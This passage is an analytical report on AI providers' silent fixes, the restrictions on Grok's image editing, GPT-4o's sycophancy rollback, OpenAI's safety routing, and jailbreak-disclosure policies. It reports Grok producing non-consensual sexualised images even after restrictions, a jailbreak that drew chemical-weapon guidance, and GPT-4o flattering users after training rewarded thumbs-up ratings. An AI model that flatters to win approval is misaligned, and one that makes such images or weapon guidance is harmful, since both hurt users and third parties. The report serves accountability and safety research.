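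It is uncertain whether the published prompts have matched the deployed ones since then. In July 2025 xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new version automatically. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the collection was still available in May 2026 and covered the main chat assistant and several other features. Its availability does not show that xAI's servers were using the same text.

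Users can ask Grok for its prompt and compare the answer with the version on GitHub, but this is unreliable. One subscriber found that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, did not show its prompt. Willison first thought this was deliberate, then learned that it might be a display fault. Another user did get a prompt, but Grok may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

Programs that run on the user's computer are easier to check. In July 2026 xAI released the code of Grok Build, its coding agent, after users discovered that it had been uploading their files to xAI's cloud storage. The code includes the agent's system prompt, and users can run the program from that code. However, xAI published the code as a single change, so nobody can see how the earlier versions differed.

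### Restrictions on editing photographs

Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images posted on the platform. Many used it to undress people in photographs. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) explains the method. The estimate for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

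Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and set a deadline of 9 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By 6 January, officials in the EU, France, India, Malaysia and Brazil had also condemned the images, and users could still make them that day (Fortune, 2026). xAI and X responded with a series of restrictions, most of which the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) later set out.

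| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children | Images of adults |
| 9 January | Image generation limited to paying users | Paying users, and by one later account free users too |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X blocked from editing real people into revealing clothing | Grok's separate chatbot and app |
| 20 January | Tighter limits on images of real people in revealing clothing, worldwide | Apparently the standalone app |

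xAI's changes to Grok's image rules were mostly policy fixes. The company decided who could use the feature, where and for what, and then needed filters to enforce those decisions. Limiting a feature to subscribers is easy to enforce but doesn't stop a subscriber from misusing it. It is much harder to tell whether a photograph shows a real person, whether that person is an adult and whether they consented, and Grok had no way to check consent.

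On 14 January X also announced a rule that, according to DW, blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The same request could therefore fail in one country and succeed in another, so a test result would apply only to the tester's location.

Outsiders began testing immediately. By 16 January The Guardian had used Grok to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test, in which nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the subject had not consented.

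Reuters reporters found that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests for sexualised images between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January (*Grok still produces sexualized images*, Irish Examiner). ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The reporters also found far fewer sexualised images from Grok's public account, so the 14 January restriction had worked where it applied.

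The two batches happen to fall on either side of the 20 January restriction. The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The drop is therefore only weak evidence of an improvement, and the 67% rate strongly indicates that the chatbot still did what xAI said it had restricted.

Reuters asked what had changed between the batches, but neither company answered, so for the reporters, at least, this was a silent update. The 20 January date comes from a letter the companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March. The reporters could not identify the update from Grok's behaviour either, because only seven of the 24 unsuccessful requests produced a message calling the request inappropriate. The others produced no reply, a generic error or pictures of different people, any of which could have resulted from a safeguard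 or a malfunction.

### The Dutch court's test of the repair

Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and X on 4 February demanding that they stop the images. The companies' lawyers gave a substantive answer 30 days later, denying that Grok's chatbot or its features on X permitted non-consensual sexual images of real people or child sexual abuse material.

At a meeting on 9 March, Offlimits said its tests showed otherwise. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts and the dates, much as a software vendor asks for the steps to reproduce a flaw. Offlimits made a sexualised video from a real man's photograph that same day, and sent the companies examples on 11 March. This was 48 days after the last restriction in the table.

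A single success is enough to disprove a claim that the safeguards cannot fail, though it doesn't show how often they do. The companies had also argued in court that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, and the judge noted that this contradicted their denial. They also admitted that they had not tested prompts specifying a child's age, because the law forbids making such images. The law is a real obstacle to testing, but without those tests the companies had no direct evidence for their claim.

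On 26 March the court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. Each company faces a fine of €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million. The ruling is provisional but, unlike a public promise to fix the problem, it makes xAI responsible for keeping the safeguards working.

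In June 2026, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* reported that dozens of public links on Grok's website still led to sexualised images or videos. The images and videos had no creation dates, so some may have been made before the restrictions. Even so, the links show that preventing new images and removing old ones are separate tasks.

Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content but kept it open (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, Ofcom, 2026). The Commission's investigation was unresolved in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok.

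### Undoing a change and adding a restriction

| | South Africa replies | Antisemitic posts | Sexualised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change went live | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 am | 7 July 2025, about 11 pm | About 29 December 2025 |
| xAI noticed | Not stated | Morning of 8 July | Not stated |
| First known measure | Behaviour stopped within hours | Replies disabled after 16 hours | Child-safety filters after 6 days |
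| Outside evidence on the repair | Users saw the behaviour stop | Related problem in Grok 4, patched by 15 July | Still possible after 70 days |
| Explanation | Late 15 May | Late 11 July | In stages, partly through a court case |

The prompt repairs were faster partly because xAI could undo a recent change and return Grok to behavior it roughly knew. The image repairs required new rules and filters because xAI was trying to keep a popular feature while removing one use of it. It could have acted as quickly as in July by switching off all editing of photographs of people until the filters worked. That would have stopped harmless edits too, but Anthropic accepted a similar loss when it withdrew Fable 5, although under a government order.

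xAI also left a better public record of its prompt edits. A reader can find the sentences it added on 15 July 2025 and judge whether they address the complaint. Its lawyers described the January safeguards only in general terms, and publishing the system prompt would not reveal how a separate filter works. The Dutch court ordered xAI to explain in writing how it had complied, but only to Offlimits.

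## GPT-4o: an update withdrawn and conversations rerouted

Three weeks before Grok began bringing up South Africa, OpenAI also had to withdraw a retrained version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault called sycophancy, and OpenAI restored the old one within days. That September, OpenAI began sending some emotional conversations to a model other than the one the user had picked, and users found out before OpenAI told them it had started.

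### Four days in April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored feedback and usage over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The prompt edit came about two days after the update reached all users, and the full repair came about four days after. OpenAI published no measurement of how well the prompt edit worked.

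OpenAI found that, besides giving empty compliments, the model reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account of the episode.

The fault came from the training OpenAI gives a model after it has learned from text. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

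A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. Someone asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher on the main signal alone. But if approval makes up 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores 6.9 and the honest one 6.8, so training makes flattering answers more common.

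On 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later it explained that the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they seemed to have weakened the main reward signal used in training, which had been limiting sycophancy.

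### Why the tests approved the update

Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also ran safety tests and had its own experts talk to the model. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of real users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

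None of the offline evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The results looked good because a model can flatter people and still do mathematics well. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm a user who has no bad intentions.

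The A/B test results were also good, but they were poor evidence that users were better off. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used those ratings to judge it, so the test was likely to miss problems that the training had caused. A person who has just been told that a risky plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, weeks before the consequences appear. The average rating can also hide rare harm, because it still rises if most people enjoy slightly warmer answers and one in a thousand gets dangerous encouragement.

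Some of the expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' warning was vague, but a short delay would have given OpenAI time to find out what they had noticed and write a test for it.

### What OpenAI promised

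Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first account thin but compared the second to a good report on a software outage. It contained several commitments:

- OpenAI would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement or an indirect measure.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its checks before release.
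- In some cases, volunteers would try an update before everyone else.
- It would announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and list their known limitations.

The last promise responded to OpenAI's failure to explain the April update adequately. Its *Model Release Notes* entry for 25 April mentions "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users could not have learned from this that the model might agree with them more, and OpenAI later admitted that the entry had too little information.

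In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a GPT-4o update with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements". It said it would like to tell users exactly how the model's answers had changed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. That is a fair reason for an imprecise notice, though OpenAI can still report what its testers noticed.

### The release notes through 2026

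The table compares some later changes with the promise to announce them. Its entries come from the model notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* and, for October 2026, a copy in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

| Change | How OpenAI announced it |
|---|---|
| o4-mini, new version less than a week before 6 June 2025 | No entry in the model notes until OpenAI withdrew it |
| GPT-5 made warmer, 15 August 2025 | Entry with a result from sycophancy tests |
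| Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2, 10 January 2026 | Entry on 4 February, 25 days later |
| Five updates to tone or style, January to May 2026 | Entries describing the improvements, without known limitations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol changes, 6 August 2026 | Blog post, but no entry in the model notes |
| Less flattery in GPT-6, 29 October 2026 | Entry stating which plans it affected |

The August 2025 entry is the best evidence that OpenAI changed its practice. Users had complained that GPT-5 was too reserved, so OpenAI made it friendlier, which could easily have brought sycophancy back. This time OpenAI tested for sycophancy and reported no increase. It gave no scores, so readers could not judge how sensitive the tests were.

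The January 2026 case is the clearest failure to give notice. OpenAI deliberately shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because it had found that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened thinking time on the Extended setting, which people choose for more thorough work. It disclosed both changes only when it corrected the mistake, so a customer who noticed worse answers in January would have found no explanation in the model notes. OpenAI also based the deliberate change on what users seem to prefer, the kind of evidence that had misled it in April 2025.

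OpenAI has been worst at keeping its promise about limitations. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice could occasionally reduce audio quality and produce unintended sounds resembling adverts or music. The five tone and style entries of 2026 have no such warnings, though at least one of those updates probably had a drawback worth mentioning.

A customer who read only the model notes would also have missed the August 2026 changes to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI announced them elsewhere, in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), and issued a safety document about the updated models. Because OpenAI spreads its announcements over several pages, someone investigating a change has to check them all.

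Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches, because a cancelled launch leaves no public trace. The o4-mini case suggests that the checks before release can still miss problems. OpenAI had meant to change the length of the model's answers, but it withdrew the new version in under a week after its automated monitoring found more flagged content. Flattery has also been harder to remove than the April rollback might suggest, since OpenAI was still reducing it in GPT-6 eighteen months later.

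### Sending sensitive conversations to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* described a plan to route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. This would happen regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI planned to use reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

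OpenAI said this would begin "soon" and gave no date. Its ChatGPT release notes for late September cover parental controls and a new way to shop but not the start of routing. Users discovered the routing on 27 September when they examined the technical data behind their conversations and found the name of an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety.

The next day, the pseudonymous writer Lex published 48 exchanges with that data in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025). In one pair, the model the user had selected answered a plain request to shorten a reply, but the safety model answered when the user added praise and a pet name for ChatGPT to the same request. Other rerouted messages expressed simple affection.

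Lex concluded that OpenAI had contradicted its own announcement, but OpenAI had offered acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation and had not promised to limit switching to such cases. The data are good evidence that switching took place and affected some people who were not in distress, but weak evidence of how often this happened, because all the exchanges came from one user's tests and an AI model sorted them. The data also can't show whether OpenAI intended such a wide trigger or its detector was making mistakes.

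Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". The system routed each message separately, so a switch to another model was temporary, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. Turley compared the routing to the existing practice of sending difficult questions to a reasoning model.

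The comparison is only partly convincing because these users had selected a particular model, which some were paying for, rather than leaving the choice to ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn off the routing or easily see when it happened.

Routing first appeared in the release notes on 3 October, in the third paragraph of an entry about a new version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's faster model. OpenAI had retrained that model to respond better to distress and would now use it for many of the sensitive conversations it had been sending to the slower reasoning model. Within about a week of the discovery, OpenAI had changed both the model and the routing, and this time it announced both changes.

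OpenAI continued to reroute conversations after it retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the dispute, from ChatGPT in February 2026. In September 2026 it stopped automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers to a reasoning model for hard questions, but said ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

### Finding out which model answered

Asking ChatGPT which model was answering, as Turley suggested, was unreliable. A model can reliably identify its version only if its training or instructions contain that information; otherwise, its answer may be a guess. Some replies were labeled "Used GPT-5", and OpenAI warned on its help page about the label that a model's description of itself could be wrong and that users should trust the label. A user quoted that page in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a forum discussion started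 by a subscriber, Diana (2025).

The label was also easy to miss. One participant in Diana's discussion found it on a computer only by hovering over a small icon, and could not find it in the mobile app. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* reports that the label was visible, but that the menu still showed GPT-4o as the selected model. None of these accounts establishes whether the label existed when routing began.

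In August 2026, users complained in another discussion on OpenAI's forum, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, that a smaller model was answering under the label "5.6 Sol". One cited a technical field that named GPT-5.5 mini. Someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of an account's activity, and that it could not give details. The reply did not address whether the label was wrong.

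OpenAI may have good reason to keep its criteria secret, but that doesn't justify a false label, if there was one. OpenAI's November 2026 help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT notifies users if a safeguard temporarily restricts their usage. It does not say whether the notice names the replacement model, as Anthropic's notices for Fable 5 do.

### What complaints can and cannot show about trust

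The accounts of the routing dispute from TechRadar, The Decoder and OpenAI's forum contain complaints but no survey, experiment or usage figures. They show that some customers felt deceived, but not how many did, whether they stopped using ChatGPT or whether a notice would have satisfied them.

People who complain are also not typical users. Many of those who objected in September were attached to GPT-4o's warm style and had already protested when GPT-5 replaced it as the default in August. Some would probably have been just as angry about an announced switch, because they disliked the new answers. To separate anger about the new answers from anger about the lack of notice, one would need to compare users who got the same switch with and without notice.

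Diana's post shows how hard it is for a user to prove that something has changed. She scored GPT-4o's fiction on seven qualities, such as emotional layering and rhythm, and found that the total had fallen from 14 out of 14 to 4 since about 9 October. But she chose the qualities, compared different scenes and knew while scoring which scenes came from before the change. Even if the decline was real, OpenAI might have rerouted her messages or altered GPT-4o, or she might have had a run of poor answers.

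The replies to Diana suggest that silence can damage trust by leaving users to guess at a developer's motives. Several users decided that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to save money, and one pointed out that GPT-5 cost developers less than GPT-4o. Another replied that prices may reflect competition more than running costs. Neither could settle the question, because only OpenAI knew what had triggered each switch. If OpenAI had published a list of triggers, users could have compared it with their own conversations, though it would not have convinced everyone.

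OpenAI could measure the effect on trust with its existing A/B testing system. It could show a prominent label to one random group of rerouted users and the current small label to another, tell both groups afterwards what had happened, and count cancellations. If 5% of one group and 6% of the other cancelled, about 8,000 users in each group would give OpenAI an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Relying on ratings would be risky, because users in the April update's A/B test liked a model that OpenAI soon had to withdraw.

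### The case for changing first and explaining later

OpenAI was right to edit the system prompt late on that Sunday in April before publishing its explanation, because delaying a better response until an announcement is ready does not help a person considering suicide that night. According to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the September safety features, while others thought OpenAI was treating adults like children.

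The retrained model may have helped many people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 3 October update, which more than 170 mental health experts worked on, reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI uses its own detailed guides to good and bad answers in such conversations for both training and measurement, so the figure partly reflects how well the model learned OpenAI's standards. The figure also measures the new model, which OpenAI announced on the day its release began. It is not evidence that routing, which began unannounced a week earlier, protected anyone.

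A notice inside the conversation could itself do harm. Someone who has just confided in ChatGPT may feel rejected on learning that another model has taken over, and may choose milder words next time to avoid the switch. This is a good reason to keep the label discreet and phrase it kindly, but it doesn't apply to a public notice that routing exists, which most people in a crisis will never read. OpenAI has since published such notices without apparent difficulty. For example, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safeguards for danger that builds up over a conversation.

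OpenAI's release notes support the objection that users would ignore frequent notices. They have 16 entries for 29 September 2026 alone, ranging from subscription prices to a tool for taking meeting notes, and a change in how ChatGPT handles distress would be easy to overlook among them. The sentence about continued safety switching appeared near the end of an entry about a discontinued setting.

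But a notice can be useful even if few people read it. Only a handful of users examined the technical data in September 2025, and within a day the head of ChatGPT had to answer their findings publicly. Journalists, developers and researchers would read a log of behavioural patches and tell others about the important ones, and OpenAI could log urgent changes after they take effect. The paragraph OpenAI published on 3 October would have been enough notice of the September routing if it had appeared a week earlier.

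## Who accepts reports of AI flaws, and proposals for a common channel

A provider cannot start fixing a privately discovered flaw if the finder has nowhere to report it. CAISI worked directly with OpenAI's staff, Radware and Zenity reported through Bugcrowd, and anyone on X could see what was wrong with Grok. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in private may have no way to report it, because many companies that accept reports of software flaws exclude jailbreaks.

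### What 264 AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI companies receive reports of flaws in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. The University of Edinburgh researchers took the companies from product lists in nine AI categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. The lists cover model developers, makers of AI applications and sellers of machine-learning tools. The researchers excluded companies that only put a chatbot on their website. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bug bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites publish security contacts, through search engines and on the company's own site.

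They found no reporting channel, not even a security email address, at 96 companies, or 36%. They may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too. Of all the companies, 40% paid for reports, 16% had a formal policy without payment, and 8% gave only a contact. Only 8% of model developers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

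Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Whether they accepted a report depended heavily on the kind of flaw.

| Flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

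The 27% figure for jailbreaks means that three of the 11 policies that address them accept reports. Those three companies are about 1% of the 264, and if one more of the 11 began accepting reports, the share would rise by nine percentage points. The other companies do not all refuse such reports, since a policy that never mentions AI may still cover it. The coding company Cursor's policy does not mention AI, but the company has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

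Promised response times relate most directly to how quickly flaws are fixed. Of the 48 policies that mention AI, 65% contain a commitment on timing, compared with 31% of the other 120. In total, about 68 of the 264 companies, or a quarter, make such a commitment. The commitments range from a reply "within 90 days" to one "as soon as possible". Piao and colleagues count promises to respond together with promises to resolve a flaw, so their figures do not show how many companies commit to a repair date. They also did not test whether companies keep these commitments.

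Mentioning AI in its policy probably doesn't make a company respond to reports faster. The policies that mention AI are more complete in almost every respect, and many were written by model developers, which tend to have the fullest policies. A company can also promise a quick response in a policy that excludes jailbreaks.

Companies gave several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said that the reports showed no real effect on security, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that the problem could not be reproduced reliably and two that it could not be patched. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Whether a flaw affects other users' accounts is a sensible test for conventional security, but it works badly when the user wants help with a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

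### What the largest developers accepted in 2026

The Edinburgh study covers policies up to August 2025. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, has reported jailbreaks. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers including OpenAI. Both would gain from better terms for testers. The table relies on their account for OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

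| Developer and subject | Who can report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants | Paid, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, biological and similar weapons | Invited researchers | Paid, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid, no confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, other jailbreaks | Anyone, by email | Outside the bounty programme |
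| Google | Users, through feedback buttons and a legal form | Outside the security programme |
| Meta | No specific route described | Outside the security programme |
| xAI | Anyone, by email | Outside the bounty programme |

Anthropic offers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in its weapons bounty. Participants may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's terms are just as broad, with all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

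Keeping the prompts and answers secret makes sense because a prompt that no longer works on one model may work on another, and an answer about a biological weapon stays dangerous after the fix. But OpenAI also requires secrecy about communications, which prevents a finder from revealing when OpenAI received a report and when it announced a fix, even though those dates would not help anyone build a weapon. Outsiders are therefore especially unlikely to learn how long the most dangerous jailbreaks took to fix.

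Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. A finder can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the programme after the government forced Fable 5 offline. But cyber and biological risks also differ. Security researchers are used to publishing their work, and defenders can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas there is no comparable way to protect people from a biological weapon.

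Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving such weapons. This is too strong for Anthropic, whose bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic lists another address where its users can report jailbreaks.

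It is less clear what finders can expect after they report a flaw. In the May policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but it does not say whether either promise covers jailbreaks. It also asks finders not to reveal that a flaw exists until it gives written permission, and it sets itself no deadline for giving it. Anthropic does set deadlines when it reports flaws in other companies' software.

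### Google's objection and a report without a reply

Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, as Peng and colleagues did when they retrained a classifier in 2024.

Both claims can be true, because retraining a classifier can quickly stop most attempts that resemble a reported jailbreak, while making a model resist jailbreaks in general remains a long research problem. Google's argument would justify not promising a complete fix, or perhaps not paying for reports that Google expects to keep receiving indefinitely. But it is a poor reason not to collect reports, because a developer working on a long-term solution also needs to know which attacks succeed.

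Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting routes in Google's products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe, but they get no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. They can also submit a form for unlawful content, though Google warns that doing so does not guarantee action. Both routes concern a particular answer and have no place to describe the method that produced it. A developer who sees only the answer may block that subject but leave the jailbreak working on other subjects.

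The outcome at xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, was worse. The company excludes model behaviour from its bounty programme and directs reports about it to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

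This is one finder's account of one report, and xAI may have fixed the weakness without telling him. But he could not know whether anyone had read his message, which makes it hard to decide whether to warn other developers or contact a government.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may encourage companies to stay silent. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help someone prove negligence. They have no evidence that this explains xAI's response, and ignoring reports is a risky way to avoid liability, because the finder still has a copy of the message and could show that the company received it.

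### From standard reports to a shared form

Researchers have proposed several remedies since 2024, each dealing with a different obstacle between a finder and a repair.

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee began with the difficulty of deciding whether an unpredictable system has a flaw. Under their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, a developer would publish an extended model card describing what the model is for and how it should behave. Someone reporting a flaw would then show that the model departs from the card often enough to matter. For example, if the developer states a failure rate of at most 1% on some kind of request, a tester might report five failures in 100 attempts. If the true rate were 1%, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 300 such tests. An automated process would help to reproduce the problem, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

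This approach suits faults such as bias or flattery, where one bad answer proves little, but it suits weapons instructions less well, because one answer may be enough to cause harm. A developer could also escape reports by promising very little, although Cattell and colleagues propose extending a card's scope to cover common uses that the developer had not foreseen. Organisers tested the approach at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where participants worked from detailed model cards and an independent panel ruled on disputes. The trial showed that such a panel can work at an event, but the developer had less at stake there than it would with a product on sale.

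In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025) proposed that testers submit standardised flaw reports, and that developers protect good-faith testers from legal action and set up programmes to receive the reports. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds a checklist for testers and proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to every affected developer.

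Legal protection matters because testing a safeguard usually means asking for something the developer's rules forbid. To the developer, a careful tester can look just like an abuser. Piao and colleagues found a promise of protection in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the rest. Such promises have limits. Anthropic, for instance, decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its promise covers legal action but does not mention account suspension.

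The next proposal, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), came with working software. It first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Nine allowed some form of public disclosure and eight had a process for coordinating with other organisations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The systems' forms ranged from 7 questions, for OpenAI's bounty on Bugcrowd, to 53, for a system run by MITRE.

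Most of the forms asked for the model's name but not its exact version, the user's location, or whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a flaw. The access route matters because, as the OpenAI cases show, ChatGPT users and developers can have different safeguards on the same model. Only two of the forms asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public, which a developer needs to know when deciding what to fix first.

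FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone use it maliciously?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool rejects the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but the finder can fill in up to 30. The tool produces a file that other organisations' computers can read, and the finder can download it and send it directly or choose recipients from a list.

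### The route through CERT/CC

CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs between companies since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can send reports into VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle its cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report. If they think a report warrants it, they contact the affected developers and any companies that have built the model into their own products. They can also assign a CVE identifier and publish a notice.

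This could help most with flaws that resemble ordinary software faults, such as one in a tool that many AI products share. Jailbreaks fit less easily because they often won't qualify for an identifier under the CVE Program's rules, and OpenAI does not assign CVEs for model behaviour. CERT/CC cannot make a developer reply, but it could still pass on a jailbreak report privately, and a message from a known coordinator may get more attention than an email from a stranger.

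The FLARE-AI form lists dozens of possible recipients, but when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called it a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations". The exact number is unpublished. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Advising on the form does not commit a company to accept reports from it, and the list of organisations consulted does not include xAI.

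No one yet knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the team fix confusing questions, but Longpre and colleagues leave the tool's effect on reporting and coordination to future research.

### A clearinghouse that publishes repair times

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearinghouse that would do more than forward reports. It would check who submitters are, take reports all year and grade each jailbreak against a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and give developers a limited period to fix the problem. It would then help finders publish and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish the number of jailbreaks reported for each model, their severity and how long they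 took to fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also ask developers to take several steps without waiting for a common channel, including narrowing their confidentiality agreements, publishing their severity criteria and sharing jailbreak data with one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use this agreement.

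Published repair times would let outsiders compare developers. If a developer added a crude filter on the first day and retrained its classifier on the twentieth, the clearinghouse could publish both dates and how often the original jailbreak and some variations of it still worked after each change. The clearinghouse would also have to list rejected and open reports.

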